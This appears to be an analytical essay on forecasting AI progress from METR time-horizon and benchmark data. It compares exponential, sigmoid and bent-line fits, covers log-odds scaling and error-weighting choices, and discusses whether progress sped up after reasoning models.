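Bends on METR's chart can also come from the tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape from the data and found a curve that is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. This means a half-hour task is barely harder for AI than a two-minute one, and going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,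 although both are tenfold increases.

METR's line would bend twice even if AI ability rose at a perfectly steady rate, because horizons would rise sharply as they crossed the flat stretch and then more slowly again. Nguyen and Fithian's version predicts results on held-out tasks better than the straight-line one, though they don't dispute the overall exponential trend. The flat stretch may exist because human times on short tasks include a lot of overhead. When Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of people doing 5- to 15-minute tasks, they found that reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer often took between 25% and 75% of the time.

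### METR's comparison of curves

In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic fits for 12 frontier models. The exponential fit had an R² of at least 0.96 with every version of the data and method they used, while the other two fitted poorly.

A rough check is to compare a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola that each pass through GPT-2's time horizon of 2 seconds and o3's 110 minutes. For March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, the straight line gives 73 minutes, the exponential 7 minutes and the hyperbola 6 seconds. GPT-4's actual horizon was about 4 minutes. The hyperbola also becomes infinite less than a day after o3's release.

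However, a high R² on a log axis can't distinguish an exponential from a logistic curve. If 13 models were released one early doubling time apart and all lay exactly on a logistic curve, with the last at the inflection point, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of their horizons would have an R² of 0.997. That is higher than METR's minimum, even though the last model's horizon would be half of what the early exponential predicts and the slope on the log axis would have halved.

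Kwa and colleagues chose not to fit curves with more parameters because, with only 12 AI models and a good two-parameter fit, they expected extra parameters to capture noise and worsen the forecasts. A double exponential can always match an exponential, because e^(ct) is close to 1 + ct when *c* is small, which makes ln *y* nearly a straight line. It will therefore fit at least as well even if the true trend is exponential. They saw no sign of the levelling off found in a logistic curve, and thought it essentially impossible to predict whether a plateau would come, when, or how long it would last. They also noted that forecasts from curves able to diverge to infinity tend to be very uncertain.

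These are good reasons to describe past data with an exponential, but weaker reasons to forecast with one, because a forecast that uses only the exponential omits the uncertainty about which curve is right.

A forum post, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, shows how large that uncertainty is. Its author fitted a single statistical model to METR's results on the newer task suite and tried four shapes for the growth of AI ability. Ability on this scale is roughly the logarithm of the time horizon, so linear growth in ability means exponential growth in horizons. The four shapes predicted left-out data about equally well, but they gave very different dates for a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years:

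| Growth in ability | Growth in time horizons | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | Superexponential, as fitted | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | Superexponential | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

The author also fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimated range for that date was almost the same as the range assumed before fitting, so the data contained almost no information about the date.

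Thomas Kwa replied that METR has results going back to GPT-2 and that he would expect a straight line or a power law that bends up slightly to fit the full series best. The author then added the older models, and the four shapes still scored about the same. But the longer series has a visible kink that no single smooth curve fits well, so their similar scores don't show that any of them is right.

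The data therefore allow very different forecasts. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits a sigmoid to METR's time horizons and forecasts a plateau in the near future, while others extrapolate the same points along an exponential.

### How far off fitted ceilings can be

Statisticians have measured how well logistic fits recover a known ceiling. Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, ran about 35,000 fits on simulated data. Their rule of thumb is that the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%. (Modis later quoted the same result with 95% confidence.)

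METR's data fall far short of the second condition, since errors by a factor of 2 are common. Checking the first condition, that the data cover half the curve, requires already knowing the ceiling. The rule also assumes that growth is logistic.

Sigmoid fits tend to put the ceiling too low. According to Modis, who had by then fitted well over 15,000 real series, every fitting program flattens the curve as early and as low as it can, and noisy data make this worse. To compensate, he runs several fits with different weights on the data points and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He replied to critics that this was within the expected error.

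Sandberg and colleagues found the same bias when they fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic at successive dates. Until the epidemic reached its real inflection point, the fits placed that point close to the forecast date. Early estimates of the ceiling also tend to settle at about twice the current level. Both errors are the same mistake, because a logistic curve reaches exactly half its ceiling at its inflection point.

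In another test, they estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy points, the last at 27% of the true ceiling of 1, and repeated this 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. They conclude that knowing how a process works improves the forecast. That may be true, but their method started from the assumption that any ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely. The average of that range is already 1, so the assumption could explain much of the second result.

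*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports that data from the early and middle parts of logistic growth determine the growth rate well but are consistent with an extremely wide range of ceilings.

Forecasts of when or where growth will level off can be much too early or too low. Sandberg and colleagues describe how the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. For decades, later forecasters kept announcing an imminent peak while production kept rising, even though oil is finite and the data are plentiful. In July 2020, a peer-reviewed paper used a logistic model to predict 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many cases.

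Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to expect growth to slow early and sharply. By that advice, a forecast needs evidence beyond the fit if it puts the inflection point of AI progress at about the present and the ceiling at about twice the best current model. AI progress may well be about to slow, but a logistic fit would tend to produce this forecast even if it weren't.

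### Exponential curves through percentages

Benchmark percentages, by contrast, have a known ceiling, yet people still fit exponentials to them. In March 2026, Ethan Mollick published "The Shape of the Thing" on his AI blog, *One Useful Thing*. The post included exponential curves through the scores on four benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A reply on Substack, *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, goes through the charts one by one.

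The GPQA scores run from about 12% to 94%. The exponential fitted to them reached 100% at the end of 2025, after which the chart held it flat, and it lay above the scores of all eight of the latest models. On GDPval, which compares AI models' work with that of human professionals, the exponential fitted well, but it stood at 87% on March 5 with a doubling time of 237 days, so it would have passed 100% around April 21. The curve for a set of pencil puzzles would also have passed 100% in April, and the curve for Humanity's Last Exam, where no model had reached 40%, would have done so in early 2027.

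A percentage score cannot exceed 100%, so a score of 25% can double only twice and a score of 50% only once. Such a score can grow exponentially only while it is low, and fitting an exponential curve to a series that reaches 94% is a mistake. Mollick had conceded in a separate post on X that he technically meant logistic improvement.

The critic is right about the curves but draws too strong a conclusion in calling the GPQA chart evidence that AI improvement is slowing. Scores on a test capped at 100% have to level off near the top, however fast the models improve. The critic considers this possibility for GPQA and turns to the other three charts, but those also plot percentages, and the longest has only nine data points.

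The usual remedy is to plot the *log-odds* of the score, which is the logarithm of the odds of success. For a score *p*, written as a fraction:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds of a score *p*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), is 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, and it has no upper limit. If *p* follows a logistic curve over time that rises from 0 to 1, its log-odds is k(t − t₀), which is a straight line. Forecasters can extend that line without predicting a score above 100%.

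The log-odds scale assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%. Faulty questions lower the real ceiling, and lucky guesses raise the floor. On some of METR's shortest tasks, a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time. If the ceiling is *c* and the floor is *g*, the formula for a score *p* should be ln((p − g)/(c − p)).

Correcting the ceiling can change the measured gain substantially. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%. With a ceiling of 100%, that is a gain of 0.37 in log-odds. With the 93.5% ceiling that MMLU's faulty questions imply, the gain is 0.81, more than twice as large.

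The log-odds scale also magnifies noise near its ends. On a test with 200 questions, going from 100 correct answers to 101 adds 0.02 to the log-odds, while going from 198 to 199 adds 0.70. A perfect score has infinite log-odds. METR's success curves have a similar problem. They predict almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there can shift a model's horizon, as in Lewis's example of Claude Opus 4.6. METR tried capping the predicted success rate at 99.5% to reduce this effect.

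Treating equal steps in log-odds as equal improvements assumes that a logistic curve correctly links ability to score, the assumption Lewis questioned in the ECI. A straight line in log-odds is therefore convenient for forecasting a score, but it doesn't prove that ability is rising steadily.

A score can level off while horizons keep doubling, as on the earlier invented benchmark of one-hour tasks. METR models the log-odds of success on tasks of a fixed length *t* as β(log *h* − log *t*), where *h* is the horizon. If *h* grows exponentially, log *h* rises in a straight line, so the log-odds does too and the percentage follows a logistic curve. A GPQA chart that flattens at 94% is therefore equally compatible with horizons that are still growing exponentially and horizons whose growth has begun to slow.

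## One dataset, two forecasts: the sigmoid dispute over METR's time horizons

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a February 2026 preprint, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania looked for a ceiling in METR's data. They fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of 15 models that METR counted as record-setters, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The fitted curve's inflection point was June 6, 2025, eight months before the preprint. They concluded that the data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth.

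METR saw no sign of a plateau in the same data. It described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as on trend in its evaluation of the model, and Kwa and colleagues had dismissed a logistic fit because it put the inflection point far in the future. The two sides agree on the horizons and differ only on which curve to fit to them. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR's estimation procedure never uses release dates, so it can't build an exponential trend into the results.

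### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

METR's line and the sigmoid have these equations:

log h = a + b · d

h = γ · σ(δ₁ · d + δ₂)

Here *h* is the time horizon and *d* is the release date. In the sigmoid, γ is the ceiling, δ₁ sets the steepness, and δ₂ shifts the curve along the time axis.

Both teams used least squares, but they squared different errors. METR compares the logarithms of the measured and predicted horizons, while Ge and colleagues compare the horizons in minutes. Suppose a curve predicts twice the measured horizon for both the oldest and the newest of the 15 models:

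| | GPT-2 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Measured horizon | 2 seconds | 173 minutes |
| Predicted horizon | 4 seconds | 346 minutes |
| Squared error in doublings | 1 | 1 |
| Squared error in minutes | 0.001 | 29,929 |

If a curve misses GPT-2 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by the same number of doublings, the two misses count equally when error is measured in doublings, but the miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max counts about 27 million times as much when error is measured in minutes. In minutes, a curve that gives GPT-2 a horizon of 10 minutes, 300 times too high, is penalized no more than one that is 10 minutes off for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the six models with horizons above half an hour, which all came out within 12 months of each other.

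Measurement error is a good reason to fit the logarithm of the horizon. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 81 to 411 minutes, or about half the estimate to a little over twice the estimate. An error of that many minutes would be impossible for GPT-2, whose horizon is much shorter. When errors grow in proportion to the horizon, a fit in minutes gives the most weight to the noisiest measurements. Someone who wants to predict the next model's horizon might reasonably care little about GPT-2, but dropping the old models leaves very few points to estimate the sigmoid's ceiling, steepness and date.

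The sigmoid fits the older models badly. In a rough refit with the same inflection date, horizons double about every three months in the early years. Extended backwards, the curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 20 seconds, compared with the 5 minutes that METR measured, and GPT-2 a horizon of about a ten-thousandth of a second. These errors are small when measured in minutes rather than as ratios.

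Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27.37 for the sigmoid and 339.93 for METR's exponential. The square roots give typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes, both much smaller than METR's uncertainty about any of the latest models. Ge and colleagues warn that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the teams fitted their curves by minimising different measures of error and the comparison uses the sigmoid's.

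That choice accounts for most of the gap. Fitting an exponential to the horizons in minutes, as they did with the sigmoid, reduces its error from 340 to roughly 80. The sigmoid still fits better on this measure, but it has three adjustable parameters and the exponential has two.

Fitting a sigmoid to the logarithms of the horizons gives a very different inflection date. On a log axis the horizons bend upward, which no logistic curve does. On the task suite that both teams used, METR found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period but 109 days since 2024. The logistic curve that best fits such data has a ceiling so high that it is practically an exponential. The inflection point can therefore fall in the past or in the distant future, depending on whether the forecaster minimizes squared errors in the horizons or in their logarithms.

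### Base capability multiplied by reasoning

A good fit to six recent models would be more convincing if there were a reason to expect a plateau, and Ge and colleagues propose one. They think that progress from larger models and more data slowed, and that reasoning training, which began with o1, then kept horizons rising. Reasoning training has brought rapid gains because it is still new, but they expect those gains to level off too.

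Their second model puts this into an equation:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

"Base" and "reasoning" are sigmoid functions of the release date, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each term contributes. Suppose a model has a horizon of 30 minutes without reasoning, and reasoning multiplies this by 4. The horizon becomes 2 hours, and the same multiplier would apply to a better base model.

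The fitted inflection points are November 21, 2024 for base capability and June 6, 2026 for reasoning. The model's projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, then levels off while METR's curve keeps rising.

The data contain very little evidence for the first date, when base capability supposedly passed its inflection point. The last of the 15 models that clearly lacked reasoning training was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from a month earlier. Most of the later models combine a new base model with reasoning, and a high horizon could come from either. If base models kept improving quickly after 2024, the equation could attribute their gains to reasoning.

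Ge and colleagues also tried exponential functions for the two parts. The mean squared error was 203.69 for the sigmoid version and 2,874.67 for the exponential one, and they take this as a sign that sigmoid growth is more plausible within their model. But setting γ₂ to zero reduces the exponential version to METR's single exponential curve, which had an error of only 340, so the exponential version could have done much better on this measure. It did worse because they fitted it to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks and only afterwards calculated the error in minutes, which makes the comparison a poor guide to which kind of growth is right.

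### Can a product of sigmoids look exponential?

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about what happens when several technologies multiply one another and each follows a sigmoid. They simplify the product to:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here *x* is time, *k* is the number of technologies, and α, which must be at least 2, is the gap between their inflection points. The theorem bounds the product above and below. The product grows like e^(kx) before the first inflection point and stays between 1/4 and 1 after the last.

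Each factor grows like e^x until shortly before its own inflection point and stays close to 1 afterwards. The growth rate of the product is therefore roughly the number of technologies that have yet to level off. With three technologies and a gap of 4, it falls as follows:

| | Start | First inflection | Second inflection | Third inflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Growth rate | 2.98 | 2.48 | 1.50 | 0.52 |
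| Doubling time | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 1.34 |

Ge and colleagues describe this as exponential progress that continues at a declining rate until the final inflection point. The doubling time becomes almost six times as long along the way. The logarithm of the product is a sum of curves that all bend downward, so the product bends downward on a log axis from the start, whereas METR's horizons bent upward.

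The fitted model avoids this problem through the "1 +" in its equation. A new technology starts by multiplying the horizon by 1, which changes nothing, and its effect can grow from there. If three technologies arrive one after another and each eventually raises the horizon tenfold, the horizon goes from 1 minute to 10, then 100, then 1,000. On a log axis, this looks like a staircase, or much like a straight line if the steps overlap and come at regular intervals.

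This version supports their main idea better than the theorem does. The line goes flat after the third technology unless a fourth arrives, but it looks the same up to that point either way. Ge and colleagues accept that the forecast then depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will come, and that the horizon data can't show whether it will. They also acknowledge that nobody has validated the assumption that the parts multiply, and that two parts may be too few.

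The forum post *METR Time Horizons* independently supports the expectation that gains from reasoning will slow. It predicts that horizon growth will probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. This fits Ord's point that scaling up reinforcement learning has become expensive. However, predicting slower growth is a much weaker claim than predicting a plateau.

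### Adding waves together

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, also model AI as a series of S-curves, but they add the curves instead of multiplying them:

L(t) = a₀ + a₁ · σ((t − m₁)/w₁) + a₂ · σ((t − m₂)/w₂) + …

Each wave has its own size *a*, midpoint *m* and width *w*, and a₀ is the starting value. If the waves are added together, later ones have to be much larger than earlier ones to keep growth exponential. For example, growing from 1 to 10, then 100, then 1,000 requires waves that add 9, 90 and 900, whereas if the waves are multiplied, three tenfold improvements are enough.

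Jin and colleagues fitted their model to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems built since the 1950s, and checked the current wave against counts of AI papers. They estimate that this wave was growing fastest around 2024 and will fade between about 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental breakthrough starts a new one. They conclude that a technological singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

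These counts measure how much AI work people produce, not what the systems can do. Researchers could publish fewer papers each year while the best model improved faster than ever. The fitted midpoint of about 2024 is also suspicious because it falls so close to the end of the data in 2023. Sandberg and colleagues' logistic fits to a simulated epidemic similarly kept placing the inflection point close to the forecast date. Ge and colleagues' inflection dates for total horizons and for reasoning, June 2025 and June 2026, fall within seven months of their last data point.

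### Both curves missed the next models

Ge and colleagues don't state the sigmoid's ceiling, but it must be twice the curve's height at the inflection point on June 6, 2025. The models released on either side of that date are o3, with a horizon of 94 minutes on the original suite, and xAI's Grok 4, with 109 minutes. That puts the ceiling at around 200 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed the sigmoid's ceiling. METR added the model to its tracker on December 19, 2025, almost seven weeks before the date on the preprint, with a horizon of 289 minutes. The preprint's 15-model dataset stops just before Opus 4.5. The measurement didn't rule out the ceiling, since its confidence interval started at 110 minutes, but including it would have changed the fit. In a rough refit in minutes that includes Opus 4.5, a sigmoid with a ceiling of 1,000 minutes fits about as well as an exponential. METR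 had warned that small differences in the data can lead logistic fits to "wildly different asymptotes".

The next table compares the measured horizons of later models with approximate predictions from the sigmoid and from an exponential fitted to the logarithms of the same 15 horizons. The measurements for the two Opus models include METR's March 2026 correction.

| Model | Sigmoid | Exponential | Measured by METR |
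|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 170 minutes | 140 minutes | 293 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 180 minutes | 180 minutes | 719 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 190 minutes | 220 minutes | At least 960 minutes |

The sigmoid and METR's seven-month trend were both far too low, though the sigmoid was slightly closer for Opus 4.5. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the paper first among mistaken sigmoid forecasts because the next model landed well above the sigmoid, but that model also landed well above METR's trend.

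METR originally forecast a one-month (167-hour) horizon in mid-2029. Early February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, is six doublings earlier at 207 days per doubling. Halving 167 hours six times gives a forecast of 2.6 hours for that date. METR measured 12 hours, which the original trend line would reach about 15 months later.

Earlier models had also been above the trend line, but by less. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were one to three months ahead of it. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) said horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper. Doubling every seven months would have multiplied them by 2.4.

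Some of the excess comes from changes in measurement. Both curves used horizons from METR's original suite, while the 2026 figures come from the enlarged suite, on which GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours, then corrected this to 12 hours in March. Dividing the corrected figure by 1.55 to adjust for the change of suite still leaves more than seven and a half hours.

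Other reasonable choices would lower it further. In its review of modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that counting only the private tasks, which developers can't have seen, cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop comes mainly from excluding the five public RE-Bench research problems, on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine because Opus 4.6 is generally strong at such optimisation problems.

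Successive cuts of 40% for private tasks, 35% for a different success curve and 30% for errors in the human times would reduce Opus 4.6's time horizon to about 200 minutes. The sigmoid's ceiling would therefore hold only if all three corrections applied without overlapping. The same corrections would also lower some of the horizons used in the original fit, which would lower the ceiling.

The second model is little more accurate. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026, when an exponential through the 15 models reaches about 5 hours. Opus 4.6 had more than twice that horizon five months earlier. The broader idea that gains from reasoning will run out could still be right, since it doesn't depend on these fitted numbers. But METR's January 2026 suite would be a poor test of it, because the suite could miss a plateau above 16 hours.

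### How much of the argument survives

Ge and colleagues say they aimed "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", not to produce a rigorous forecast of their own, and that continued exponential growth is plausible. A failed sigmoid doesn't refute their claim that these forecasts are fragile. The failure of METR's original line supports it, as does the forum analysis described earlier, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*.

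They were also right that METR had given numerical comparisons for only a few alternatives to the exponential. One of the original paper's main authors wrote the METR note. He agrees that many people overstate how precise the measurements are, but he stands by the core results.

The claim that the data supported a near-term plateau about as well as exponential growth holds up less well. It depended on measuring errors in minutes and on a dataset that did not yet include the next model. *Position*, the version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues more firmly against exponential growth. It replaces the question in the preprint's title with the statement "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", and its abstract says that the data don't support exponential growth even in the short term. The later models do depart from METR's seven-month exponential, but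 they lie above it.

*Position* also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts, and this dispute suggests what that would require. Forecasters could publish predictions, with ranges, for the next few models and agree in advance whether to measure errors in minutes or in doublings. They would also need to use the same task suite throughout, because METR's change of suite alone added 76 minutes to GPT-5's horizon, more than the difference between the two curves' predictions for any model in the table.

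## Whether progress sped up: start dates, breakpoints and choice of models

The models that overshot both forecasts lay well above METR's seven-month line, so time horizons had probably begun to double faster. How much faster depends on where the fit begins. METR's January 2026 table gives three doubling times from one set of measurements:

| First year in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year |
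|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times |

The doubling time itself gets shorter, so the speed-up is more than the steepening that any exponential shows when horizons are plotted in minutes on a linear axis. *METR Time Horizons* gives another figure in its title, tenfold growth per year. This is equivalent to a doubling every 110 days, which falls between the doubling times in the last two rows.

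### What a later start changes

A fit that starts in 2019 averages slow early progress with fast recent progress. A rough calculation from the horizons Lee lists, with GPT-2 added, shows when the pace changed.

| From | To | Growth | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019), 2 seconds | GPT-4 (March 2023), 4 minutes | 120 times | 7.1 months |
| GPT-4 | o1 (December 2024), 40 minutes | 10 times | 6.2 months |
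| o1 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), 12 hours | 18 times | 3.4 months |

Nearly all of the speed-up seems to come after o1. But METR's estimate for a single model can easily be off by a factor of 2, and the estimate for o1 affects two of the three rows. If o1's true horizon was 80 minutes, the last two doubling times become 4.8 and 4.4 months, and the speed-up starts in 2023 instead.

A least-squares fit depends less on any one model, but this advantage shrinks when the window is short. If each model's horizon has an independent error of about half a doubling, the slope is uncertain by about 0.06 doublings a year with 15 models spread evenly over seven years, and by about 0.27 with eight models over two years.

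METR's 2019 and 2024 fits differ by much more than that, about 2.3 doublings a year. Errors shared by the recent models are also an unlikely explanation. The two trend lines diverge by about four doublings between early 2024 and November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, so such errors would have to make the newest horizons 16 times too long compared with those from early 2024. METR has discussed corrections to the January figures for the fitting penalty, the success curve and the human times. Together these would shorten a horizon about fivefold if each took its largest value and none overlapped. Growth in horizons on METR's tasks therefore almost certainly sped up, though the amount is uncertain.

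METR also suspected a change before most of the data came in. It noted in its original report that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every 3 to 5 months, but according to *METR Time Horizons*, that estimate was driven by only six data points. With later models included, the doubling time since 2024 on the same task suite was 109 days, or 3.6 months. The later fit overlaps with the earlier one, so it isn't a fully independent test, but it's better evidence than a bend noticed only in hindsight.

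### How a search for a breakpoint exaggerates the change

Instead of comparing start dates, a forecaster can fit a line that bends once:

y = a + b · t + c · max(0, t − τ)

The last term is zero before the breakpoint τ, so the slope is *b* before τ and *b* + *c* after it. To find τ, software tries many dates, fits the line for each, and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared errors.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the forecaster also needs a rule for when the bend is worth having. A common choice is the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC):

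BIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + k · ln n

Here *n* is the number of data points, *k* is the number of fitted quantities, and RSS is the sum of squared errors. The fit with the lowest BIC is preferred. With 16 models, adding *c* and τ increases the BIC penalty by 2 · ln 16, or about 5.5, so the bend is worth including only if it reduces the RSS by at least 29%.

Even with such a rule, the search favours dates that make the change look large. Suppose eight models come out at equal intervals and score 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9. The true rate is one point per release throughout, but the last model scored two points too high by luck.

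| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth model | 0.91 | 1.55 | 1.7 | 1.27 |
| Sixth model | 0.95 | 1.91 | 2.0 | 0.72 |
| Seventh model | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.0 | 0 |

The best-fitting breakpoint is at the seventh model, where a bend fits the data perfectly, and the estimated rate of progress triples there even though the only change was one lucky score. An earlier breakpoint spreads the effect of that score over more models, so the ratio of the new rate to the old one is smaller.

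Ordinary significance tests produce too many false alarms when they are run on many possible breakpoints. If a test has a 5% false-alarm rate for one date chosen in advance, running it on ten independent dates would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Tests of neighbouring breakpoints share most of their data, so the real figure is lower than 40%, but it's still well above 5%.

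A forecaster can avoid this by choosing the date beforehand for reasons other than the scores, such as the introduction of a new training method. They can also judge each curve by how well it predicts the scores of models left out of the fit.

### Epoch's test on four measures

Epoch AI took the second approach in its April 2026 study, which compared eight curves on each of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. Three of the curves consist of straight lines (a single line, a line with at most one bend, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models). The other five curve upward smoothly, ranging from a slight curve to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a fixed date.

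The method is called *expanding-window cross-validation*. For the ECI, Epoch first fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions missed the later ones. It then added one more observation, refitted the curve and measured the misses again, repeating this until the data ran out. Epoch decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff. A curve that bends to follow noise gains no advantage under this method, because it predicts the next models' scores wrongly.

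Because Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, a constant doubling time counted as no acceleration.

On three of the four measures, Epoch found strong evidence that progress since 2023 had sped up rather than followed a single straight line. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. The reasoning line starts with a one-off jump and then rises two to three times as fast as the non-reasoning line. Several smooth upward curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. It decided which curves were close to the best by dropping observations and checking whether the ranking changed, a method it describes as approximate and not a formal test.

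The jump can be mistaken for acceleration. If reasoning had produced a one-time gain of a few points and left the pace of improvement unchanged, a single curve fitted to all the models would still have steepened around the switch. Fitting the two groups separately allows for both a jump and a change in slope, and Epoch found both.

A jump can also make the trend appear to change earlier than it did. Suppose reasoning models start *D* points above the old line and gain *s* more points a year than it does. Extended backwards, their line crosses the old one *D*/*s* years before the jump. With a jump of 3 points and an extra 7 points a year, that is about five months too early. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch believes a faster ECI trend began in early 2024. A jump might explain why that date is months before OpenAI announced o1 in September.

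#### Which models to count

Epoch repeated the analysis with four ways of choosing and weighting models. The first kept only models that set a new record, and the second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the record scores into a daily series, one by holding the best score flat until the next record and the other by drawing a straight line between records.

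The daily series guard against a bias from release schedules. If a company splits one upgrade into ten small releases, a least-squares fit has ten points for that period instead of one. With one value per day, every month has about the same weight, however many models came out in it. Epoch's broad conclusions held under all four methods.

These are still conclusions about the past. Nobody could have drawn the trend line for reasoning models in June 2024, because none were on sale yet, and Epoch chose its candidate curves knowing what had happened. The split describes the change well but doesn't help predict when the next one will come.

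Labelling models as "reasoning" models also doesn't establish what caused the speed-up, because developers began using more compute to generate answers and more reinforcement learning within the same few months. All three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much.

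WeirdML was the exception, where a single straight line fit best. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change of slope would be hard to detect.

### Did new benchmarks bend the trend?

Lewis instead suspects that the tests caused the 2024 bend, and that the ECI and METR's time horizon share the same flaw.

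Around the time reasoning models appeared, researchers released many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The ECI includes these benchmarks, so it gives more weight to the skills that reasoning models are best at. A model that is unusually good at mathematics therefore scores higher than it would have on the older mix of tests.

The newer benchmarks also separate models more sharply. Their slopes in Epoch's equation are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of benchmarks from before 2024. Without the penalty Epoch uses to limit variation in the slopes, the ratio is about 2.

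METR's suite has a similar join between the one-step SWAA tasks and the longer HCAST tasks. A long task is roughly a chain of single steps, so a small gain in reliability per step produces a much bigger gain in HCAST score, as it does under exact-match scoring. Lewis finds that models' raw scores started to rise faster at about 25%, close to where the SWAA tasks end. In METR's original paper, a fit to the HCAST tasks alone also gave a steeper trend than a fit to the full suite.

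This account would explain why progress on WeirdML didn't speed up, since WeirdML is one test with a shallow slope and nobody kept adding harder benchmarks to it. The mathematics index falls between WeirdML and the ECI. One of its main benchmarks predates 2024 and has a slope 30% to 40% lower than the later ones, and the index's bend looks smaller than the ECI's.

Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Steeper benchmarks shouldn't bend the ECI trend by themselves, because Epoch estimates each benchmark's slope and allows for it. The bend would be an artefact only if the new tests had changed what the index measures, or if their success curves had a different shape from the old ones. The slopes also come from the same fit as the capability scores. If reasoning training really did produce a burst of progress in mathematics and coding, benchmarks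 in those subjects would look unusually steep for that reason alone.

The join between SWAA and the longer tasks in METR's suite comes too early to explain all of the speed-up. SWAA tasks take a person at most 30 seconds, and GPT-4's horizon was already about 4 minutes. The doubling time still fell from about 6 months between GPT-4 and o1 to about 3 months afterwards, when every horizon was well past the join. This argument isn't decisive, because METR fits one curve to all the tasks, so failures on short tasks can still distort a long horizon. The comparison also relies on o1's horizon, which is a noisy estimate.

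The hypothesis also has trouble explaining the size of the speed-up. Even if the whole difference in slopes had carried over into the index, it would account for a speed-up of 1.5 to 2 times, while Epoch found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast. A change in the tests could plausibly explain part of the bend, and perhaps most of it at the low end of Epoch's range. Researchers could check by running models from 2023 to 2026 on one fixed set of benchmarks, half of them from before 2024, and comparing the bends in the two halves.

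### Anthropic's two breakpoints

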